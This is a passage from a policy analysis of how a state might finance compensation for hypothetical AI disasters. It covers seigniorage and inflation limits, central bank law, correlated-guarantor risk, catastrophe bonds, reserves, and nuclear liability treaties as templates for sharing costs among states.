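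| 200% | 1.1% | 1.2% | $366 billion |

At the peak of the curve, where inflation is 65%, the state could pay for event A in about ten weeks, event B in five and a half years, and event C in 81 years. Printing money faster would raise less revenue. These parameters are invented, and a population that had switched to electronic payments might hold far less cash, but any version of the curve has a maximum.

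An unexpected jump in prices can raise much more, but only once. If prices rose by half overnight, the state's $30 trillion of existing bonds would lose a third of their real value, in effect transferring $10 trillion from bondholders to the state. Investors who feared a repeat would then demand higher interest on new bonds. In the United States this could happen quickly, because about a third of the federal debt matures within a year.

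### Why refusing to print may only postpone it

Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace asked in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (1981) whether a determined central bank can keep inflation low when the legislature won't control its deficits. Seigniorage, σ, adds a term to the earlier formula for the primary surplus s that holds the debt ratio b steady. With r as the real interest rate and no growth, it becomes:

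s + σ = r × b

If the legislature won't change s, seigniorage has to cover whatever is left. The central bank can delay this by letting the state borrow instead, but the debt grows with interest. Lenders will eventually refuse to hold more of it, and the central bank will then have to create more money than it would have needed to at the start.

Suppose the invented state borrows $3 trillion for event B at a real interest rate of 3%, and never raises taxes to pay for it. Covering the interest immediately would take extra seigniorage of 0.3% of GDP. If the central bank refused to create this money for 20 years, the debt for event B would grow from 10% of GDP to 18%, and the extra seigniorage required would rise to 0.54% of GDP. Sargent and Wallace also showed that tight money can fail even in the short run, because people who foresee the later inflation hold less currency, which pushes prices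 up now.

For event C, the interest would be 4.5% of GDP a year, more than double the most that seigniorage can raise in this example. The state would have to raise taxes, cut spending, default or let prices jump. If the real interest rate were only 1%, seigniorage could cover the interest, with prices rising about 28% a year.

The argument depends on the interest rate exceeding the growth rate, which was not true of the United States for much of the past two decades. It also assumes that the legislature never gives in. A central bank that refuses to print money might force Congress to raise taxes, and Sargent and Wallace accepted that the result depends on which of the two has to adapt to the other. Few legislatures would want to tax disaster victims, though, so in event C the central bank would probably be the one to adapt.

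### Legal limits on central banks

Laws try to keep legislatures from simply ordering the central bank to pay.

| Central bank | Direct finance for the government | Purchases of government debt from investors | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Not allowed, because it may buy Treasury debt only in the open market | Allowed, with no fixed limit | Congress, by ordinary law |
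| Bank of England | Possible through a government overdraft, the Ways and Means facility | Allowed | Parliament, by ordinary law |
| European Central Bank | Banned by Article 123 of the EU's treaty | Allowed, unless they get around the ban | Every EU member state, by changing the treaty |

Congress has relaxed the American rule before, letting the Federal Reserve buy up to $5 billion of debt directly from the Treasury from 1942 to 1981, with some gaps. In April 2020, the British government and the Bank of England announced a temporary extension of the government's overdraft at the Bank, but the government raised what it needed from investors instead. British ministers can also instruct the Bank on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", subject to Parliament's approval.

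The euro area's rules are much harder to escape. The EU's Court of Justice has approved large bond purchases, but in a 2018 case it relied on safeguards such as limits on how much of any one bond the ECB could hold. A euro-area state facing event C could not count on the ECB to buy debt worth one and a half times the state's GDP, and could not change the law alone.

American law bars the Federal Reserve from buying bonds directly from the Treasury, but it can still buy them from private investors. During the pandemic, it bought bonds equivalent to half the government's borrowing this way. The ban means private investors must buy first, which puts a market price on the debt, and it leaves the decision to buy with the central bank. If Congress promised $45 trillion to victims, the Federal Reserve could legally finance the payments indirectly, but Congress could not force it to without passing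 another law.

### How much pandemic spending raised inflation

American consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest rate in four decades. Economists agree that relief spending contributed but disagree about how much, mainly because it coincided with factory closures, shipping delays and, from February 2022, the war in Ukraine.

Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed (2022) compared the United States with other rich countries, where supply problems were similar but governments gave households less money. They estimated that fiscal support may have added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. François de Soyres and colleagues (2022), economists in the Federal Reserve System, studied how government support increased demand for goods when production could not keep up, and estimated the effect on US inflation at about 2.5 points. Neither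 estimate can fully separate the effect of government support from other factors that made the American recovery unusual.

Julian di Giovanni and colleagues (2023) used a model of the whole economy, including how industries supply each other, to divide inflation by cause. They attributed about two-thirds of the inflation the model produced between December 2019 and June 2022 to demand, and at least half of that, or a third of the total, to fiscal stimulus. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023) estimated equations for wages, prices and expected inflation. They concluded that energy prices, food prices and shortages caused most of the early surge, and that an overheated labor market mattered little at first but more later. Their result doesn't rule out relief payments as a cause, because some shortages arose when households spent government money on cars and furniture, and the model counts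 these as shortages whatever caused them.

Robert Barro and Francesco Bianchi (2023) compared inflation across OECD countries with the rise in each government's spending, adjusted for the size and maturity of its debt. They estimated that inflation covered about 40% to 50% of the extra spending by reducing the real value of government debt. Bondholders bore that part of the cost, although no legislature had voted to tax them.

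None of these estimates allows a reliable forecast for an AI disaster. If relief worth 25% of GDP added 3 points to inflation, scaling in proportion would give a little over 1 point for event B and about 18 points for event C, but inflation is unlikely to rise in proportion to relief. In 2020 many workers were idle, and CBO expected that spring's relief laws to raise output by 4.7% that year. New money can help idle restaurants reopen, but if an attack has destroyed the transformers that a region's factories depend on, extra spending will mostly raise the price of the goods still available.

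### Fixed sums that lose their value

US consumer prices rose by about 19% between January 2020 and December 2023. A victim awarded a fixed $100,000 at the start of that period and paid at the end could have bought only what about $84,000 bought at the start.

Slow inflation also reduces the real value of a ceiling. If Congress capped an AI indemnity at $200 billion and never revised it, the cap would be worth $135 billion in today's money after 20 years of 2% inflation, or $91 billion at 4%. The Price-Anderson Act partly avoids this by requiring regulators to adjust the nuclear industry's contributions for inflation at least every five years. An AI law could index both its ceiling and unpaid awards to inflation, but the state could not then use inflation to reduce the real value of what it owes.

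A state that issues its own currency can always credit the dollars it owes, but it can't create nurses or houses the same way. Suppose it created $45 trillion after event C, the victims spent it all within a year, and everyone else spent their usual $30 trillion. If the country still produced as much as before, $75 trillion would be spent on goods that used to cost $30 trillion, and prices would rise to two and a half times their old level. The victims would get 60% of the country's output for the year, worth $18 trillion at the old prices, and everyone else would get the remaining 40%.

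This calculation is crude, since many victims would save their awards and much of the output would be things they did not need. But it shows that new money gives the people who receive it after a catastrophe a larger share of what remains, at the expense of everyone else who holds money or earns a wage. That may well be fair, and a government might choose it deliberately. Someone whose local hospital has burned down can use the money to outbid other patients for a bed elsewhere, but the country will have no more beds until it builds them.

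### Modern Monetary Theory and event C

Supporters of Modern Monetary Theory (MMT) think that whether a state can "afford" such a payment is the wrong question. Stephanie Kelton's *The Deficit Myth* (2020), which makes their case to a general audience, distinguishes users of a currency, such as households and Ireland, from issuers, such as the United States. An issuer with a floating exchange rate and no foreign-currency debt can never be forced to default. On this view, the government creates money whenever it spends, and it taxes to give people a reason to want the currency and to limit their spending. It sells bonds to manage interest rates, not because it needs the cash. Its spending is limited by inflation, which starts when it tries to buy more than the economy can produce. Legislators should therefore ask whether workers and materials are available, and raise taxes or restrain other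 spending if they aren't.

For event B, this gives much the same answer as ordinary debt arithmetic. $3 trillion spread over five years is 2% of GDP a year, and a country with some idle builders and factories could probably supply what the victims needed. An MMT economist would worry less about interest, since the central bank can set the rate, even at zero. Most other economists would reply that a central bank holding rates at zero has given up its main tool against inflation.

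The theory offers no way around the shortage in event C, and its supporters don't claim that it does. By their own test, the state would have to limit everyone else's spending to make room for the victims'. If it paid the $45 trillion over 15 years and taxed back the same amount, taxes would have to be higher by 10% of GDP in each of those years, rising from a fifth of the economy to nearly a third. Even if the state paid no interest on the delayed awards, this increase would exceed the largest primary surplus considered in the earlier section on state credit.

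MMT supporters also propose a job guarantee, under which the state hires anyone who wants work at a fixed wage. After event C, this could put survivors to work clearing rubble and rebuilding, which would do more for the victims than paying out the same money while those people sat idle.

The United States managed a shift of resources on this scale during the Second World War. It ran a deficit of more than a quarter of GDP in 1943, while the Federal Reserve held long-term Treasury yields at or below 2.5%. The government also raised taxes steeply, rationed food and fuel, and controlled prices. Inflation reached double digits once it lifted most of the controls in 1946. But wartime output grew greatly, because factories were intact and millions of people had been out of work when the war started. After event C, the economy would have just lost part of its capacity to produce, and paying for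 the event at the 1943 pace would take more than five years.

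## When the disaster also damages the guarantor

Most of the calculations for event C assume that GDP stays at $30 trillion while the state raises $45 trillion for the victims. But a disaster of that size would probably shrink the economy the state taxes. The state would then be a correlated guarantor, one whose ability to pay falls in the same event that triggers the guarantee.

### Flood insurance from a company on the same river

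Suppose a homeowner pays a local company $3,000 a year to insure a $300,000 house beside a river that floods about once a century. That price would be fair if the company could pay every claim in full, but it has sold the same policy to the owners of all 1,000 houses on the river and holds only $30 million. A flood would bring $300 million in claims, so each owner would get $30,000, which makes the policy worth $300 a year. If the company had invested its $30 million in mortgages on those houses, and the flood halved the value of the mortgages, each owner would get $15,000 and the policy would be worth $150 a year.

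Banks call this problem "wrong-way risk". The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international rules for banks, describes a specific form in which the nature of a contract makes one party owe more just as it becomes more likely to default. The Risk.net article *Wrong way risk* explains that ordinary models miss this because they estimate the size of the debt and the debtor's creditworthiness separately. A budget score calculated by multiplying a promised payout by its probability has a similar flaw, because it assumes that the state will pay in full.

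The textbook chapter *Wrong-way Risk and Credit Derivatives* uses the example of the monolines, specialist bond insurers that guaranteed large amounts of mortgage-backed debt before 2008. When the American housing market collapsed, banks needed to claim on these guarantees, but the same collapse was ruining the monolines.

### Government debt in Barro's disasters

*Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) includes a similar failure in a model of share prices. In the G7 countries, shares have returned about 7 percentage points more per year than short-term government debt, a gap that ordinary recessions are too mild to explain. Barro argued that investors demand the extra return because they fear rare disasters such as wars and depressions.

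In the model, output grows steadily with small random changes, but each year there is a probability p of a disaster that cuts it by a fraction b. The government repays its debt in full in normal years. In a disaster, there is a probability q that it partly defaults and lenders lose a fraction d of their money. After a disaster, they can therefore expect to receive this share of what the government owes them:

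1 − q × d

Barro estimated these numbers from 35 countries in the twentieth century. Excluding postwar demobilizations, GDP per person fell by 15% or more 60 times, so p is about 1.7% a year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. Barro judged that governments partly defaulted in 25 of the 60 cases, so q is about 0.4. Rich countries rarely refused to pay outright, and more often let inflation reduce the real value of their debt. Barro set d equal to b because government debt and shares did about equally badly in major wars.

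If event C cut output by a third, the model would give a 40% chance that the state's creditors lost a third of their money. This is probably too optimistic, because the model holds q fixed however much the government owes, and event C would more than double the state's debt. The estimate of q is also rough, because it depends on Barro's judgment about which countries were directly involved in a war, and full data on returns exist for only 21 of the 60 cases.

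The kind of disaster made a large difference. The table gives average yearly returns after inflation, each based on between three and nine cases.

| Disaster | Shares | Short-term government debt |
|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | −15.3% | +7.5% |
| Later depressions in Latin America and Asia | −27.8% | +6.7% |
| First World War | −16.0% | −9.0% |
| Second World War | −13.5% | −18.0% |

Government debt held its value in slumps but lost it in the world wars. An AI disaster that mainly ruined investors might resemble the Depression, and the state could probably keep its promise. The wars would be a closer comparison if the disaster destroyed power stations or killed many workers. The United States has a good repayment record partly because, outside the Confederacy, no war since 1815 has destroyed much of its productive capacity. Even so, Barro notes that its cancellation of the gold clauses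 in its bonds may count as a partial default.

In a model with sudden drops in output, Rebelo, Wang and Yang (2021) found that states that can't borrow much in their own currency pay more interest, can support less debt and are more likely to default.

The section on scoring used invented weights for the money the state fails to pay. Barro's model can also be used to estimate those weights. Under Barro's assumptions about how much people dislike risk, a dollar paid after output has fallen by a third is worth as much as 3.4 to 5.1 dollars paid in normal times, so the state would default when its payments were most valuable.

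### How an AI disaster could weaken the state

The IMF's October 2026 reports examine a fall in AI share prices and severe cyberattacks, but both are much smaller shocks than event C. Any account of how a catastrophe would affect a state's finances therefore rests mostly on reasoning.

Tax revenue would fall first. If the hypothetical state still collected a fifth of GDP, a drop in GDP from $30 trillion to $20 trillion would cut its revenue from $6 trillion to $4 trillion a year. Revenue could well fall further, because profits and capital gains usually shrink faster than GDP.

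Financial markets would probably add to the damage. The IMF warns that AI-linked assets now make up a large share of the stock and credit markets (The Irish Times, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, 2026). The largest cloud companies account for 10% of the world's investment-grade bond issuance, up from less than 1% in 2024 (The Business Times, *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*). AI companies also depend on one another for money. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 deals in which investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in return for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If a disaster bankrupted a developer, the companies expecting that revenue would be in financial trouble too.

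A market crash alone would probably leave the state able to pay. *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济* (葛, 2026) describes an IMF scenario in which AI investment unwinds and global GDP is up to 0.4 percentage points lower by 2028. For the invented state, that would mean about $120 billion less output a year and $24 billion less revenue. But the scenario doesn't include an attack or an accident. Vamvakidis, a senior IMF official, warned that governments have little room left to counter a crash with more spending, and that central banks will concentrate on inflation unless the shock pushes prices down.

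The disaster could also damage the systems the state needs to pay claims. The Business Times reports an IMF finding that in over 70% of cases so far in 2026, software providers had almost no time to fix a vulnerability before attackers exploited it. Trout and colleagues report that the head of the US National Security Agency told senators that in a demonstration, Mythos, an Anthropic model, had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Defenders can use the same model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to ship 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

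If an attack corrupted tax records, land registries or bank accounts, officials would have to rebuild them before checking many claims, and courts might not be able to hear disputes. In 2020, the US government paid people fastest when it already had their bank details. Damage to records could delay payments even after event A, because it doesn't require a large fall in GDP.

Victims would also compete with hospitals, police, the unemployed and failing banks for public money. *Relevance of financial development and fiscal stability in dealing with disasters* (2022) cites Koetsier's (2017) finding that extreme natural disasters raised government debt by an average of 11.3% of GDP. It also cites Klomp's (2017) estimate that a natural disaster raises the probability of sovereign default by about three percentage points. The paper is about emerging economies, and a rich state could probably borrow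 more easily.

One faulty model could cause many of the claims at once. Trout and colleagues point out that some protections reduce this risk, since AI providers run several families of models with different weaknesses and most companies that build on them keep a backup from another provider. But a government agency that relied on the faulty model could lose its own tools for processing claims. A single flaw could also make it unclear how a $200 billion ceiling "per event" applies. If the flaw caused five accidents in different industries, claimants would argue that these were five events with a combined ceiling of $1 trillion. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider defining in advance what links losses into one event, and an indemnity law should define this too.

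### What the promise is worth

If event C cuts GDP by a third, to $20 trillion, the state's debt of $75 trillion is 375% of GDP instead of 250%. That exceeds the fiscal limit in five of the nine combinations in the section on state credit, compared with three at 250%.

Let L be the victims' losses and K the most the state can raise for them after the disaster. The state can pay only the smaller of the two, so the cover it can deliver has an expected value of:

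Sum over all events of probability × min(L, K)

Suppose the state can raise at most $10 trillion after event C and can still pay in full after events A and B. Event C then contributes $1 billion a year to the expected payout instead of $4.5 billion, and the total falls from $8.5 billion to $5 billion. If developers pay a premium of $8.5 billion for unlimited cover, about 41% of it is for cover the state could not provide.

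| Most the state can raise after event C | Victims of event C receive, per dollar of loss | Expected payout per year, unlimited promise | Expected payout per year, $200 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 trillion | 100 cents | $8.5 billion | $1.22 billion |
| $20 trillion | 44 cents | $6 billion | $1.22 billion |
| $10 trillion | 22 cents | $5 billion | $1.22 billion |
| Nothing | 0 cents | $4 billion | $1.20 billion |

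The second column applies only to the unlimited promise. The state could keep the capped promise in all but the last row. The value of the unlimited cover depends on how much the state can raise after event C, which nobody can measure in advance.

The $10 trillion would also have to pay for other emergencies. If relief cost 11.3% of the original GDP, or $3.4 trillion, victims with claims under the indemnity would receive about 15 cents on the dollar instead of 22.

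### When no government could pay

An AI disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate and, as Trout concedes, no government able to pay. But a premium can still be useful because developers pay it before the disaster. Trout says the proposed fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity may do to others. Such a tax gives developers a reason to reduce the risk even if the state could never pay a claim.

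For this purpose, the fee should reflect the whole expected harm, not just the cover the state can deliver. A developer charged only for that cover would pay less for causing event C because the disaster would also bankrupt the state.

If a state of 340 million people valued each life at $10 million, it would count the death of its whole population as a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. At a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $340 billion a year, and few developers could afford their share. At 1 in a million, it would be $3.4 billion. Experts could easily give estimates that far apart in a survey, so the state would be relying on weak evidence to choose between a modest tax and something close to a ban.

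Trout would also use the fees to match developers' spending on safety research, using quadratic financing, which favors projects with many backers. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that receives $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that receives $4 million from a single developer would get no match. The method is meant to reward research that benefits the whole industry, although developers could cheat by secretly funding one another's projects.

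The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to charge developers while they can still pay. Courts would add punitive damages for smaller accidents correlated with uninsurable risks. Trout objects that courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently and that the damages might violate constitutional due process. Trout and colleagues likewise accept that nobody can insure against extinction, but think covering smaller, related risks may help control the risk of extinction.

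### Reserves

A reserve of the state's own bonds does little to solve the problem. Suppose an AI compensation fund collects $1 billion in fees and buys Treasury bonds with it, and the Treasury spends the money. When the fund needs the money back after a disaster, the Treasury has to tax, borrow or print money to repay it, just as it would have without the fund.

The bonds are more useful if the fees lead the Treasury to borrow less from investors. Saving $30 billion a year for seven years would then leave the state owing outsiders about $210 billion less, which would give it more room to borrow after event A or B. This has the same effect as paying down debt, but it gives the state no foreign currency or goods to use.

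Foreign assets offer better protection because their value doesn't depend directly on the state's taxpayers. Barro suggests in a footnote that gold, diamonds and perhaps Swiss bank accounts did better than shares and government debt in major wars, but gives no figures. An AI disaster could hit many countries at once, so it would matter which foreign assets the state held. 葛 reports an IMF finding that developed Asian stock markets tend to move strongly with AI shares, while the euro area, Britain and most emerging markets are less sensitive. Foreign government bonds would probably be safer than any of these shares.

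The main drawback of a reserve is its cost. If the state borrowed $200 billion at 5% and invested it in foreign bonds paying 3%, it would lose $4 billion a year, more than three times the expected cost of the capped promise. A $45 trillion reserve would lose $900 billion a year, and the state could not borrow enough to build it anyway. A reserve might therefore be worthwhile for a first layer of urgent payments, but not for event C. Help from other states, discussed in the next section, could add to it.

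### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds remove the need to trust a guarantor because investors hand over the money before any disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI developers. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money, and the developer would pay them a regular return. If a specified AI disaster occurred, some or all of the money would go toward compensation. Otherwise investors would get it back. Developers rated safer by an independent index would pay less.

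The article assumes that a bond loses an average of 2% of its value a year to disasters and that investors want a return of 10% to 14%. If five large developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 5% of event A and less than 0.2% of event B.

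Investors would also tend to lose money on these bonds when their AI shares were falling. AI Frontiers acknowledges this and suggests that they could bet against technology shares at the same time. That hedge also has a correlated-guarantor problem, because it would pay out only if whoever took the other side of the bet survived the crash. Trout and colleagues are more cautious about the bonds in general. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, and investors would know much less about a developer's risks than the developer does.

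Whether the bonds worked after a serious disaster would depend on the assets behind them and the terms of payment. The separate entity typically holds safe, liquid assets, but if these were the invented state's own bonds, inflation or default could reduce their value just when victims needed the money. A bond that paid only after a court ruling would be slow even in normal times and might not pay at all while courts were closed. One that paid when a measuring instrument or public record showed a specified event would be faster, but it could pay for the wrong event or miss a real disaster. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two by setting the money aside after a measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

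### Stockpiles and prevention

A stockpile of spare transformers, medicines, fuel and food stays useful even if money and government bonds lose value. The state has to guess what the disaster will destroy, and some goods expire or become obsolete, but a stockpile can reduce losses as well as help victims.

Suppose a $20 billion stockpile would cut losses from events B and C by 10%, saving an expected $300 million a year for event B and $450 million for event C. Holding it would cost $1 billion a year in interest at 5%, plus storage, which is more than the $750 million total saving. But if taxpayers value a dollar lost after event B at $1.50 and one lost after event C at $3, as in the earlier section on scoring, the benefit rises to $1.8 billion a year. A state that accounts for how poor its people would be after the disaster would therefore see much more value in stockpiles.

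Prevention helps most with event C because it doesn't require anyone to find the money afterwards. Trout and colleagues suggest "circuit breakers" that would isolate groups of AI agents behaving abnormally, firewalls to stop malicious instructions from spreading between organizations, and systems that reroute work when a major provider fails. They estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide work full time on the failures that can emerge when many AI agents interact.

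A state that can't pay its debts may spend too little on prevention. Halving the chance of event C would reduce expected losses by $2.25 billion a year. If the state could pay at most $10 trillion, its own expected payments would fall by only $500 million a year. A treasury that compared the cost of prevention only with the reduction in its own payments would ignore more than three-quarters of the benefit, for the same reason that a judgment-proof developer takes too little care.

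## Sharing the cost among states

A state that could not pay for an AI disaster alone might agree in advance with other states to share the cost. Governments have done this for nuclear accidents, under the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963 and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage of 1997. Under both treaties, several countries add public money to what the reactor's operator and its home state must pay. The sums are small, and no major accident has tested either treaty.

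### The Brussels convention

The Brussels convention builds on the Paris Convention of 1960, which holds a reactor's operator liable for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2022) lists 13 European governments, including those of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and sets out three tiers of compensation. A 2004 protocol raised the amounts but took effect only on 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention of 31st January 1963 Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2023). The table gives the earlier amounts in special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account, each worth slightly more than a pound.

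| Who pays | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, usually through insurance | At least the first 5 million SDR | At least the first €700 million |
| The state where the reactor is | From there to 175 million SDR | From there to €1.2 billion |
| All members jointly | From 175 million to 300 million SDR | From €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion |

The protocol roughly quadrupled the old total, which was worth about €370 million. But governments took almost 18 years to bring the new amounts into force, and by then inflation had reduced their real value by more than a fifth.

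Members divide the €300 million joint tier with this formula:

Contribution = €300 million × (35% × share of members' GDP + 65% × share of members' reactor capacity)

A country with 20% of the members' GDP and 40% of their capacity would pay 33% of the joint tier, or €99 million. Under the older formula, which weighted GDP and capacity equally, it would have paid 30%. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) says the heavier weight on capacity reflects the responsibility that members place on countries generating nuclear power. Members without nuclear power stations, such as Denmark and Norway, still pay the part based on GDP.

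When a country joins, the joint tier grows. If the newcomer's GDP and capacity were each a tenth of the existing members' total, the tier would rise to €330 million and those members would pay the same as before. Members owe their share once claims pass €1.2 billion, even if the operator could pay more.

### The wider nuclear fund

The CSC has a similar structure but sets its amounts differently. The treaty text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) requires the country where the reactor is to first make at least 300 million SDR available. All members then contribute to an international fund, each paying 300 SDR for every megawatt of heat its reactors can produce. Together they add another 10% of the sum of these payments, and they divide that addition in proportion to their United Nations budget assessments.

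The United Kingdom joined the convention on 1 January 2026 and expected to owe about £6.6 million per accident, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025). The memorandum doesn't show how this figure was calculated, but an estimate from round numbers comes close to it. British reactors can produce about 16,000 megawatts of heat, out of about 500,000 for all members.

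- **Capacity:** 16,000 megawatts at 300 SDR each comes to 4.8 million SDR.
- **UN assessment:** All members' capacity charges come to 150 million SDR, and 10% of that is 15 million. Britain accounts for about a tenth of the members' combined UN assessments, so it owes another 1.5 million SDR.

Britain's total is 6.3 million SDR, or roughly £6.5 million.

A cap limits what countries with many reactors pay. Unless the accident happens on its own territory, a member pays no more than a set percentage of the combined contributions, currently its UN assessment rate plus eight percentage points. The United States has reactors with about 300,000 megawatts of thermal capacity and a UN rate of 22%. Without the cap, it would owe about 99 million SDR of a 165 million SDR fund. The cap cuts its payment to about 50 million SDR. The formula doesn't require other members to cover the difference, so the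 fund shrinks to about 116 million SDR, close to the British government's estimate of £120 million.

Half of the fund is only for damage outside the country where the accident happened. Suppose the national tier runs out and victims in that country still have £900 million in losses, while victims abroad have £100 million. If a court shared the first £60 million in proportion to losses, everyone would get 6 pence in the pound. The other £60 million would go to the victims abroad, for a total of 66 pence in the pound. A country can avoid this split by guaranteeing at least 600 million SDR itself and paying foreign victims on equal terms.

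The fund had 12 members in April 2026: Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. In January they agreed to stop charging countries that have no reactors, although every member must ratify the change. It would cost the fund only about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026), because only Benin and Montenegro would stop paying. But concern about these payments is why only three African states had joined, according to the Embassy of Ghana's *Ghana Signs Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (July 2026) would allow Lithuania and Poland to join.

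China, Russia and South Korea all have large reactor fleets and belong to neither the CSC nor the Brussels convention. France belongs only to the Brussels convention, and Britain is the only country in both.

### Promises that nobody has had to keep

The CSC holds no money between accidents, although governments call it a fund. Members pay only when the country whose courts are handling the claims asks them to. The Brussels joint tier works the same way. An operator need not pay victims from the public tiers until the money arrives, so victims wait if one government pays late.

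Shanks (2025), in *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, told the British Parliament that nobody had called on the CSC fund by October 2025. There is no sign that anyone has called on the Brussels joint tier either. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened in countries outside the Brussels convention, and the CSC came into force only in 2015. Members of the Paris and Brussels conventions are still working out some of the practical details. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* describes a recent meeting at which they used hypothetical accidents to discuss how to track whether the first two tiers had run out.

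Enforcement is also weak. Britain planned to declare itself not bound by the treaty's procedures for settling disputes, as several other members have done. If Britain then refused to pay, the other governments might have no tribunal to go to. A member could not avoid a bill by resigning after an accident, however, because leaving the CSC requires a year's notice.

Britain would probably pay anyway. It joined largely because the treaty directs claims to the reactor's operator and to the courts of the country where the accident happens, which protects British suppliers and exporters from lawsuits elsewhere. £6.6 million is a low price for that protection. A government asked for $300 billion after a disaster in another country would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

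The joint tiers are also small compared with the losses from a serious accident. Compensation for Fukushima has reached tens of billions of dollars. In event A, the hypothetical $100 billion AI disaster, a joint tier the size of the Brussels one would cover less than 0.5% of the losses, and one the size of the CSC fund would cover less than 0.2%.

### Choosing a measure of AI activity

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers a similar structure for AI, in which private insurers pay first, national funds pay next and several states together guarantee the rest, but deliberately doesn't design an institution. Trout's paper on developer liability includes no international tier. Neither paper includes a formula for dividing the cost among states, so the options here are extrapolated from the nuclear treaties.

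An AI treaty would need a measure of AI activity to replace reactor capacity. Suppose three states share a $100 billion joint tier using the Brussels weights, with 35% based on GDP and 65% on AI activity. The first is the invented state, where most AI developers have their headquarters. The second hosts many data centers but few developers, and the third has neither but uses AI heavily.

| | Developer state | Data-center state | User state |
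|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Share of computing power for AI | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of AI developers' revenue | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of AI users | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Pays if the treaty uses computing power | $56.5 billion | $29.5 billion | $14 billion |
| Pays if the treaty uses revenue | $76 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| Pays if the treaty uses users | $37 billion | $10 billion | $53 billion |

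Computing power is the closest match to megawatts, because officials can inspect a data center much as they can a reactor. But the data-center state would pay nearly three times as much as under a revenue formula, for models that companies in another country design and control. Revenue is easier to link to developers, but companies can move it between countries for tax reasons, and a dangerous model may earn nothing. If shares were based on the number of users, the user state would pay the most, even though it has the least control over how developers build the models.

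The fairest compromise is probably to base each state's share on the computing power its developers use, wherever the machines are. Developers could still hide some of their computing power, and governments might refuse to disclose military systems. Like reactor capacity, computing power also would not measure how carefully anyone uses the equipment.

The treaty should set the fund's total first and then divide it among members, as the Brussels Supplementary Convention does. The CSC instead charges a fixed amount per megawatt, which works because reactors take years to build, so the total grows slowly. If computing power doubled every year and each unit carried a fixed charge, the fund would be 32 times as large after five years, and members would probably demand a new formula or leave.

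### Which state is responsible

A nuclear accident usually has an obvious host state, which pays the second tier before other states contribute. An AI disaster might involve a developer in one country, a data center in another, a business customer in a third and victims in many more. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a local court may be able to hold the company responsible, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

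The nuclear treaties avoid such disputes by assigning liability to the operator alone. Trout would likewise make AI developers solely liable for "Critical AI Occurrences." The definition might depend on the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon), or damage to critical infrastructure. Tran expects governments to argue over any such definition and doubts that they could find a workable way to assign liability when many companies contribute to one system. Small companies that build on someone else's model, especially in poorer countries, may be unable to bear the cost.

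A treaty could most simply define the host state as the one where the developer had its headquarters when it released the model. Fixing the date would prevent a company from shifting the bill to another country by moving there after an accident, but companies could still move to a state with weak rules before release. The host state should therefore pay a large first tier of the losses, like an insurance deductible, before other members contribute. Otherwise, a government could attract developers with lax regulation while other members paid for most of the damage. Tran reports that nuclear negotiators faced a similar argument about whether cautious countries should pay for mismanagement elsewhere.

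Tran also questions whether governments should underwrite AI at all, because the public would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. Rivalry between the United States and China makes a treaty even harder to reach. If the AI treaty followed the nuclear rule that the liable operator must be in a member country, and the United States or China stayed out, people harmed by models from that country's developers would have no claim on the joint tier.

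### Victims elsewhere and open-weight models

Many victims could live in countries without AI developers. The nuclear treaties mostly cover damage in member countries, so a country has to join to protect its people. An AI treaty could let countries without developers join for free, as planned under the CSC for countries without reactors, and could reserve part of the fund for damage abroad. The treaty should also exempt countries without developers from providing a national tier. Tran warns that national requirements as high as those under the Paris and Brussels conventions could exclude countries with little capital or small insurance markets.

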